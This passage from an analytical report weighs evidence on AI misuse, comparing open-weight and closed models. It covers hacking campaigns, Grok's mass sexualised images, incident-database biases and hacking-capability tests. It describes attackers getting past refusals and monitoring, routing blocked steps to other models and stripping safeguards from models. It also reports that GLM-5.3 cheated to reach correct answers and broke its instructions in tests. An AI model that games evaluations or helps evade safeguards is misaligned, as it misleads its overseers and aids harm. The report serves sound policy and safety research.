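Who first detected an operation also matters, because a case the developer's monitoring caught is evidence that the monitoring works, while one that surfaced through a tip, a hacked server or an exposed log is evidence of a gap in it. Developers report the operations they disrupted, and outside researchers tend to report those they find by chance, so neither group's publications can show what proportion of operations developers catch.

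Developers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the dates of each operation's first malicious request, first alert, first ban and last known activity, with the number of victims at each point. They should already have most of this information for their own services. The developers' reading would be right if few victims had been harmed by the first alert and few more were harmed after the ban, while the critics would be right if most of the damage came before anyone investigated.

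In the cases recorded so far, refusals by closed models up to Opus 4.5's generation did little to stop people who persisted. Monitoring has stopped real operations, but often after serious harm, and the published cases don't show how much further harm it prevented. The evidence against open-weight models is thinner, partly because nobody monitors them centrally. The Acronis case shows that a criminal can do real damage with them, and that refusals by other models can make the work harder.

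| Case | Models | What safeguards did | Who found it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude Code | Refusals failed at first; monitoring led to bans | Anthropic | A handful of about 30 targets breached |
| OALABS logs, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex | Ten blocks in over 1,000 sessions | Owner of a hacked server | At least 14 companies breached |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Claude Code, GPT-4.1 | Did not prevent the theft | Gambit Security | Hundreds of millions of records taken |
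| Talos's collection, 2026 | Mostly closed; some unrestricted | Gave little protection | Cisco Talos, from exposed logs | Varied; one operator collected data from 54 targets |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | Claude, through stolen keys | Disrupted after a month of activity | Anthropic | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |
| Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, 2026 | ChatGPT | Accounts banned; limits on location failed | OpenAI | False claims spread; nearly 100 articles placed |
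| Central African radio campaign | Claude | Refused one dangerous request; account later banned | Anthropic, after an outside tip | Daily propaganda broadcasts |
| Exposed self-hosted models, 2026 | Mainly Llama, Qwen2, Gemma2 | No provider; at least 201 machines told to drop safety limits | SentinelOne and Censys | Not measured |
| Hijacking tool, 2026 | Any model it could reach | Not tested, as the decoy ran no model | Symantec | None at the decoy |
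| Campaigns in Asia, 2026 | Claude Code, DeepSeek | Did not prevent the intrusions | Hunt.io | Intrusions in four countries in the first campaign |
| Unit 42's case, 2026 | DeepSeek; OpenAI's models refused | Some requests refused | Unit 42 | Three vulnerable systems identified in one search |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Unclear; reported as "open source" | Unclear | Security researchers | 85 accounts compromised, over 2,564 records taken |
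| Acronis's case, 2026 | Commercial, Chinese open-weight, and local models with refusals removed | Refusals pushed the operator to weaker models | Acronis | Medical and personal data stolen |

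## What does the evidence on sexual image abuse show?

Sexual image abuse is better documented than any other kind of AI misuse because the AI-made image is itself the harm. Anyone who finds such an image can count it, and trained analysts can assess it against the law and sometimes trace it to a tool. In hacking cases, investigators often can't tell whether the hacker used AI.

Most of the evidence on open-weight models concerns child sexual abuse material that offenders generate on their own computers. The evidence on closed models mostly concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X around the start of 2026.

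### The tools offenders choose

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity with legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse images, and it works to get them taken down. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as still "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 customised models on offer in one dark-web forum.

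In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) says these models appeal to offenders because they can generate images offline, on the offenders' own devices, where a provider has little or no opportunity to moderate content or detect a crime. Casper credits this to the foundation, which Casper and colleagues also cite when they call modified open-weight image models the most common tools for making such images. The claim is plausible, but it depends heavily on what one organisation's analysts have seen.

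Casper also counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly modified to lack safeguards. That figure measures how many models are available, and many of them probably don't involve images, since a paper he co-wrote refers to thousands of modified text models. Some people want these modified models for lawful work that ordinary models refuse.

The foundation's analysts have seen dark-web forums warn members against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, and some forums ban people who try to use them. Members fear that a provider could keep records and trace them. Developers' reports on banned accounts can't capture this deterrence, because people who stay away have no account to ban. However, these offenders kept making images and preferred to use tools that nobody monitors.

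Offenders would face much the same risk using an open-weight model on a hosted service, so open weights matter here because they let people work offline. Some offenders are less careful. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the foundation has linked sexual imagery of children to Grok's standalone app.

### Rising counts

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 491 reports of realistic AI-generated material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The 2025 reports contained 8,029 criminal images and videos, 14% more than the year before, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting them from the totals shows that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

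Someone could therefore use the same data to describe 2025 as a 260-fold increase, a 14% increase or a large decrease. The number of still images has since risen again. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the foundation found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The foundation warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also can't see much of what offenders keep offline or share through encrypted networks.

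The jump in videos is the strongest sign that releasing weights increased this harm. Several developers released open-source video models in 2025, and the foundation's analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. The models also let offenders do something that older tools did poorly, which a causal claim requires. The foundation says only that the releases "may also have contributed", because it doesn't record why offenders switched from images to video. A count of the videos made with each model would make the case much stronger.

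Children's own reports depend less on where analysts search. In the first half of 2026, under-18s made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. They made 397 in all of 2025, so the rate about doubled. Not all of these images involved AI, and some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the reporting service.

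In June 2026, Stella Biderman, an AI researcher who defends open models, called this the one unambiguous case where closed models are safer. The foundation's evidence supports that concession for committed offenders, but the Grok episode complicates it.

### Grok in January 2026

xAI introduced image editing to Grok on X in December 2025. Users could reply to a stranger's post and ask Grok to alter the photo, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by a European nonprofit, notes that users did not have to get round any safeguards, because simple requests worked.

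Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared an altered picture of himself. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

The reporters used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) later used an AI model to search about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made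 an image. A person then reviewed every case the model flagged.

| Source | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to early January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Same sample | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | 101 images, or about 23,000 in total |
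| AI Forensics | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | Intimate images of real people, made on explicit request | About 3% |

The results differ largely because the definitions differ. The Center's category included people in swimwear. Neither of the two large estimates involved checking for consent, so both may include images of invented people or users' altered photos of themselves. Even if both estimates are much too high, the number of victims would be enormous.

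The estimate for children needs more caution. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the Center did not establish the subjects' ages. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum. It would also be misleading to conclude from a comparison with the Internet Watch Foundation's figure of 8,029 for 2025 that Grok did three times as much harm in eleven days, because the foundation's analysts assessed each item against British criminal law and placed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category.

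### What the restrictions changed

X first limited image generation to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, and Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes the limit as in force on 9 January. On 14 January, X announced new measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

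The two AI Forensics samples used the same measure, so they offer the best comparison. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell by more than four fifths within about two weeks. The number of such images must have fallen further, because fewer people could use the tool. Verified users had made 22% of all images before the paywall and made virtually all of them afterwards. If they kept making images at the same rate, total output fell by 78%, and the number of images showing people in minimal clothing fell by about 96%. That assumption may be wrong because interest in the fad could have faded anyway, which would also confound any before-and-after study of the restrictions.

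Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition, so their 3% is not a further fall from 10%. It does show that the abuse continued for weeks after X had announced its measures. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. xAI could probably have prevented many of these images by banning those nine accounts, without improving its filters, unless the users had come back under other names.

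X's limits also left Grok's own app and website largely untouched. AI Forensics found people using them in mid-January to make images far more explicit than those on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation still found explicit material on Grok's platform in June. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that AI-generated sexual images on X extend well beyond those made with Grok, and that the company blocked the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's research on them.

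### Control without prevention

xAI had every form of control that supporters of closed models value, and it could also have switched the feature off. The speed of the improvement in January suggests that it could have prevented much of the harm from the start.

Vergnolle describes a company that had put little effort into doing so. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, while outside estimates put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. None of the three annual risk reports that X had published, as EU law requires, assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

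So Biderman's comparison holds for a closed model whose developer uses its control over the model. Grok was closed but had lax safeguards, and for several weeks it was probably more dangerous to an ordinary woman with a public account than any model an offender could have run offline. An offender with an open-weight model still had to set it up and find somewhere to share the result, while a Grok user only had to write one sentence, and Grok published the image itself. Fontana and colleagues argue that building the tool into the social network merged making an image, spreading it and targeting the victim into a single act. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies to other people.

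For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual imagery, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more images than that, though they were mostly less explicit, and images take less effort to make than videos. Nobody knows how many images people have made offline with open-weight models and never posted. The total could be very large, though images that are never shared don't publicly humiliate their subjects.

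The two bodies of evidence also concern different people. Some of the offenders the Internet Watch Foundation tracks spend months learning complicated software, and many have already left monitored services. Most of the Grok users seem to have joined in because it was easy and they could see others doing it. A paywall and a filter can discourage these users but would have little effect on the offenders the foundation tracks. Safeguards on closed models can therefore prevent much image abuse, but not the worst of it.

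### Hacking and biology

Making an abusive image takes one successful request, whereas breaking into a computer system usually takes many. Suppose a filter randomly lets through one in ten harmful requests (an invented figure). Getting a single image would take ten attempts on average, nine of them blocked. A hacker who needs help with five separate steps would average fifty attempts and 45 blocks, giving the provider far more opportunities to notice and ban the account. If hackers gave up at the first block, only one in 100,000 would get help with all five steps.

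This suggests that safeguards on closed models should work better against hacking than against image abuse, but the blocks real attackers face aren't random or independent. Attackers can reuse a way of asking that works, and they can take a blocked step to another model. The models in the OALABS logs rarely blocked the attacker at all. The extra steps in hacking help defenders only if the filter often works and the provider acts on what it catches.

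Capability also affects which models people misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation estimates that open models trail commercial ones by several months, but this lag hardly deters offenders, because somewhat older models already make realistic images. The attackers in Cisco Talos's collection mostly used closed models despite the monitoring. The dark-web forums are therefore a poor guide to whether serious hackers avoid monitored services, although more hackers may avoid them as open-weight models improve.

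The case for strict safeguards is much clearer for child sexual abuse material than for hacking, mainly because nobody needs a model that can produce such material. A developer can block it as firmly as possible and deprive hardly anyone of anything useful, whereas the same answer about hacking may help a defender as well as an attacker. Sexual images of adults fall in between, because the same edit may be abusive or harmless depending on consent. In 57 of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, but the researchers could not verify this. Providers have the same difficulty verifying users who say they are security professionals.

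Biology is less like the image case. Turning a model's answers into a weapon would also take materials and laboratory work, which give other people a chance to intervene. But biological attacks would be too rare for the figures to show the effect of a change in safeguards within weeks, as they can for image abuse. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data may also give developers of open-weight models a better option in biology. Casper reports that filtering made a model about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as earlier methods applied after initial training did, but calls this a proof of concept.

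## Why can reported incidents not simply be counted and compared?

Most of the recorded hacking cases involve closed models, but that doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous than open-weight ones. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents reflects how readily people notice and report them, how much people use the technology, and how often that use causes harm. Reporting and use both differ greatly between open-weight and closed models, so the counts could differ tenfold even if the models were equally dangerous.

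### Misuse that nobody can see

OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find, but self-hosted models leave no central log. People therefore notice and report a larger share of the misuse of closed models than of self-hosted ones, a distortion called detection bias.

This bias also affects publications beyond AI companies' own. Mengesha and colleagues note that Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches drew on Anthropic's data about 793 malicious actors, covering March 2025 to February 2026. All 793 had used Claude, because Anthropic can't see what people do with other companies' models, so the data can show what attackers do with Claude but not how many attackers prefer it.

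Even an incident that somebody notices may never reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six necessary steps: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and report it, and then the people who run the database must find the report and judge it relevant. If 70% of the incidents that reach each step passed it, only about 12% would pass all six. At 50%, fewer than 2% would.

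### Models that investigators can't identify

A victim's investigators can see what an attacker did, but often can't tell which model the attacker used. Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?* describes a database-extortion operation that Sysdig judged in July 2026 to be AI-driven, but Sysdig could not identify the model. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* attributes some of one ransomware group's scripts to Google's Gemini, but describes others as only "likely" generated by DeepSeek. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from a public database, lists the developer as unknown for almost half of the incidents.

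Leaving out incidents in which the model was not identified would probably understate the share that involve self-hosted models, though nobody knows by how much. A provider can confirm from its logs that an attacker used its model, but investigators rarely get to examine an attacker's own machine.

### The missing denominator

Comparing risks requires dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use. For example, Mengesha and colleagues found that American crash reports involving self-driving cars rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

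That calculation was possible because American regulators require companies to report crashes and the industry publishes mileage. Nobody has comparable totals for AI misuse. When Mengesha and colleagues tried the same method on AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms, they labelled the trend "unclassifiable". In Verizon's data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and they found no source for the number of attempted attacks. Attackers don't disclose how much they use AI, and most failed attacks go unreported.

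Incidents are also hard to classify when people use open-weight models through hosted services, which *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes as common. CrowdStrike describes malware from the Russian group Fancy Bear that sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, through Hugging Face's API. This case belongs with open-weight models if the question is what happens after developers release weights, but with closed models if it is whether anyone could have monitored the use.

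Operations that use both open-weight and closed models make incident counts even harder to compare. Suppose that of 100 operations, 40 use only closed models, 10 use only open-weight models and 50 use both. Counting the mixed operations in both categories gives 90 closed and 60 open-weight, a ratio of 1.5. Leaving them out gives 40 and 10, a ratio of 4, and splitting them equally gives 65 and 35, a ratio of about 1.9. The size of the gap therefore depends on the counting method, which a headline is unlikely to include.

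### Who reports, and why

AI companies have more reason to publish the operations they stop, which show that their monitoring works, than the ones they missed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that a company's disclosures partly reflect how much it invests in detection. A provider that hires more investigators may appear to have a growing misuse problem.

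A provider's rules also affect the count. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argued in a presentation that misuse of a hosted model is a security incident if the model was not supposed to serve the request. By that standard, the same request could count as an incident on a strict service but not on a lax one.

Security companies sell protection against the threats they measure. CrowdStrike reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. This figure counts all attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI made a difference. CrowdStrike also says that AI mostly improves established methods, so its detailed findings are less alarming than its headline number.

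Advocates' motives also affect which incidents they look for and how much they publicise them, though this doesn't make their reports false. Civil society groups told Mengesha and colleagues that proof of growing harm would make their campaigns more persuasive. Companies that depend on open models have the opposite incentive, to publicise the failures of closed ones.

### A worked count

Suppose that in one year criminals commit 1,000 misuse incidents with closed models and 1,000 with open-weight models. Investigators detect and report 30% of the incidents on closed models and 3% of those on open-weight models, and closed models account for 90% of all use. All these figures are invented.

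| | Closed | Open-weight | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| Reported incidents | 300 | 30 | Closed 10 times higher |
| Reports per 1% of all use | 3.3 | 3 | Nearly equal |
| True incidents per 1% of all use | 11.1 | 100 | Open-weight 9 times higher |

Comparing the raw counts, 300 reports for closed models and 30 for open-weight ones, would favor open weights. Adjusting for use would make the two kinds of model look about equally risky. Only adjusting for detection rates as well would show that misuse per unit of use was nine times as common on open-weight models.

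In practice, an observer has the 300 and 30 reports and must guess the rest. The misuse rate on open-weight models, relative to closed ones, is

(30 / 300) × (closed detection rate / open-weight detection rate) × (closed use / open-weight use).

With the original assumptions, this is 0.1 × 10 × 9 = 9. Open-weight models have the higher rate only if the product of the last two ratios is greater than 10. The next table uses the same reports with different assumptions.

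| Detection, closed / open-weight | Closed share of use | Implied true incidents, closed / open-weight | Higher rate per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 3% | 90% | 1,000 / 1,000 | Open-weight, 9 times |
| 30% / 1% | 90% | 1,000 / 3,000 | Open-weight, 27 times |
| 30% / 3% | 67% | 1,000 / 1,000 | Open-weight, 2 times |
| 30% / 9% | 67% | 1,000 / 333 | Closed, 1.5 times |
| 30% / 3% | 30% | 1,000 / 1,000 | Closed, 2.3 times |

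The values that reverse the ranking are plausible. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace by late 2025, which would leave closed models with 67%. Detection on open-weight models would reach 9% if half of the misuse took place on hosted services that caught 15% of it and detection of the other half remained at 3%.

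Collecting more reports in the same way would not help much, because they would have the same bias. A count of 30 might have come out anywhere from about 20 to 43 by chance alone, but the estimated detection rate could be wrong by a much larger factor.

Comparing one year with the next is more reliable if the biases stay the same, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. But changing the safeguards may change how much misuse investigators can see. Suppose stricter rules drive 200 of the 1,000 incidents from closed to open-weight models. Reports would fall by 16%, from 330 to 276, and a provider could present this as a success even though criminals committed 2,000 incidents in both years.

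Even a reliable estimate that misuse was nine times as common on open-weight models would not prove that releasing the weights caused the extra misuse. People who already intend to commit crimes may choose models that nobody monitors.

### What the incident databases record

Researchers usually count incidents using the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, but the two collect and label events differently.

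| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Where events come from | People submit reports, mostly news articles | An automated feed of news articles |
| Who labels them | Human editors | Language models |
| Size in Mengesha and colleagues' study | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all from English-language reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. If only the Chinese press covered an incident of misuse involving a Chinese open-weight model, that incident could easily be missing.

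Editors of the AI Incident Database fill in four main fields: who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed, and which systems played a part. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), they should add the model's name when they know it and should not guess the developer. None of the four fields covers whether the model's weights were public or its safeguards were on. A researcher could look up whether a named model's weights were public, but not whether its safeguards were on during the incident. An entry on the Hugging Face intrusion could correctly name OpenAI's models and still lead readers to think they were running with their usual protections.

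The developer's name doesn't always show whether an incident involved an open-weight or a closed model. OpenAI has released both, so counting incidents by company doesn't show how many involved each type.

The database also leaves out most cases where safeguards succeed. It includes near misses, but Atherton and McGregor say that an event usually doesn't qualify if a built-in safeguard contained it. If Claude refuses to help a criminal who then gives up, there is nothing to record. If the criminal instead succeeds with another model, there may be an entry for that model. This rule makes sense for a list of harms, but it means the database can't show how much harm refusals prevent.

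OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a more automated process, in which language models sort news events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events, then write the summaries. The system gathers articles about an event for four days, and articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event. News about the Hugging Face intrusion came out over several weeks, so that one intrusion could have produced several entries.

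*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) lists "AI model properties" among the details that the OECD monitor documents. But the monitor's entry on SentinelOne and Censys's study of exposed self-hosted models shows only broader categories, such as the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, with no fields for the model, its openness or its safeguards. The monitor also classes the study as an incident, although the entry states that the article "does not describe a single discrete incident". Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a study of a general pattern would normally be an "issue", which does not add to the incident count.

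*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that both databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. Without these, outsiders can seldom tell which safeguards were running.

Entries also vary enormously in how many harmful cases they represent. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described widespread patterns.

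Reported incidents may be increasing partly because there is more news about AI. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that the number of reported incidents was rising, but that their share of all AI-related news events remained stable. Incident databases are still useful for finding cases and for establishing a minimum count of incidents.

### Forum posts, downloads and traffic

Because incident counts are unreliable, people look for indirect measures of which models criminals use. The best-known comes from CrowdStrike, which found that forum users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model in 2025. Transmit Security cites this as evidence that commercial models remain more popular with criminals.

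CrowdStrike refers to "criminal forums" on its website, but according to the full report, the posts came from both criminal and non-criminal users. People also used "ChatGPT" as a general word for chatbots, and mentions rose when companies released new models or services went down. The largest rise in mentions of Grok came after it produced racist and explicit content. CrowdStrike attributes ChatGPT's lead in mentions mainly to its general popularity. The figure counts all mentions equally, including both complaints about outages and plans for crimes.

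Forum posts could become rarer even as criminal use grows. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts more than 22 million illicit posts about AI in the first half of 2026, but says criminals increasingly run models on their own machines and so have less need to ask for help or buy services on forums. Flashpoint calls the result a "visibility gap". Its explanation is plausible, but forum posts are weak evidence of what people do after they stop posting, and Flashpoint sells the kind of monitoring it recommends.

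Download counts measure how often people or programs fetch a model's files. One company may download the same model hundreds of times as it starts new servers, while another may download it once and serve a million customers. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that users can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, so copies can spread without being counted. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b therefore don't show how many people use it, let alone misuse it.

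Traffic shares come closer to measuring use. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and one of its investors, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The balance has since moved further towards open-weight models, which held the top five places by weekly traffic in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

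OpenRouter's customers choose among hundreds of models and may be unusually willing to try cheap ones. Its data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, which lowers the closed share, and people who run models themselves, which lowers the open-weight share. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the requests' text, so they couldn't count misuse. Even a complete token count would be a poor denominator for calculating a crime rate, because a programmer's agent can use millions of tokens on harmless work while a fraudster needs only a few hundred to write a convincing email.

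## What do controlled tests add to the record of incidents?

In a controlled test, researchers know which model they used, which safeguards were on and how many attempts they made. Incident databases usually lack all three. But nobody is harmed in a test, so its relevance to real harm depends on a series of further steps.

The model must be capable of the task and comply with the request. Its help must then give the person uplift, meaning they do better than they would have with other tools. Finally, someone must attempt an attack and succeed.

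| Link in the chain | How researchers measure it | What the measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable | Hacking or biology tasks, often with some safeguards off | Whether the public version would help |
| The model complies | Counts of refusals | Whether the answers are any use |
| A person gains uplift | Trials comparing people with and without a model | Whether such people would attack anyone |
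| Someone makes an attempt | Incident records and forecasts | Attempts that nobody notices |
| The attempt succeeds | Incident records | How much the model contributed |

If N people want to do harm, the number of extra successful attacks that a model causes is roughly N × a × c × (p₁ − p₀), where a is the share who try, c is the share of those who get the model to comply, and p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without its help. The model's capability limits p₁, and its uplift is p₁ − p₀. The formula is a simplification, because more people might try if the model is more capable.

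### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten years' security experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

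The other test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

On the simulated network, V4-Pro must have trailed the leading closed models by longer than that headline range, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading closed models for hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by a company that tests models'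 hacking ability, points to the second explanation. GLM-5.2 showed technical depth on short tasks but completed no multi-stage scenarios.

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets in exploiting them, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, scored 57.2%. Closed models had made one of their largest jumps in the few months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

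Later that month the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results that could support either side:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | – | 0 | 20 on average |
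| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder. The zero out of 41 could be cited as reassurance, though by the 3/n rule for events that have not yet occurred, it would also fit a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which could be cited as cause for alarm, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

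The reassuring result was soon out of date. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Developers have reason to publish flattering numbers, but Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI's own assessment in September found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular then tested the model, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it carried out multi-stage attacks, which GLM-5.2 had not managed, but violated its instructions in separate tests. A model that reaches the right answer by cheating may be less capable than its score suggests.

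The newest result, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months later, in October, and its weights in November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models has risen.

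| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, combined hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

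The Epoch AI estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The evaluators agree fairly well, considering how different their tests are. A reasonable summary is that open-weight models are about half a year behind in hacking, give or take two months, but AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities.

The simulated networks in the July tests were easier to attack than most real ones because they had no defenders responding to the attack, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that was built in deliberately. The networks in the December test had stronger security, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's result there is more worrying than a similar score in July would have been.

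An open-weight model that is cheap to run could be more dangerous than its average score suggests, because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimated from advertised prices that a full run on the simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 70 V4-Pro runs. Extra attempts help the attacker only if the model sometimes succeeds, and repeated failures on a real network might alert the defenders.

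### Which models comply

For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' classifiers but left their trained refusals in place. The capability gap it measured is therefore between open-weight models that anyone can download and versions of closed models that ordinary customers can't use. An open-weight model may already be more useful than Claude to an attacker who gives up when Claude refuses.

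The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so persistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. These refusals are good evidence about compliance, but they prevented the test from measuring what Opus 4.7 could do.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. Either result alone would give an accurate but incomplete picture of the model. The ExploitBench result is probably the better guide to how it would respond to real hackers, since few criminals state their purpose. Hugging Face's defenders also found the model useful because it did not refuse requests of this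 kind.

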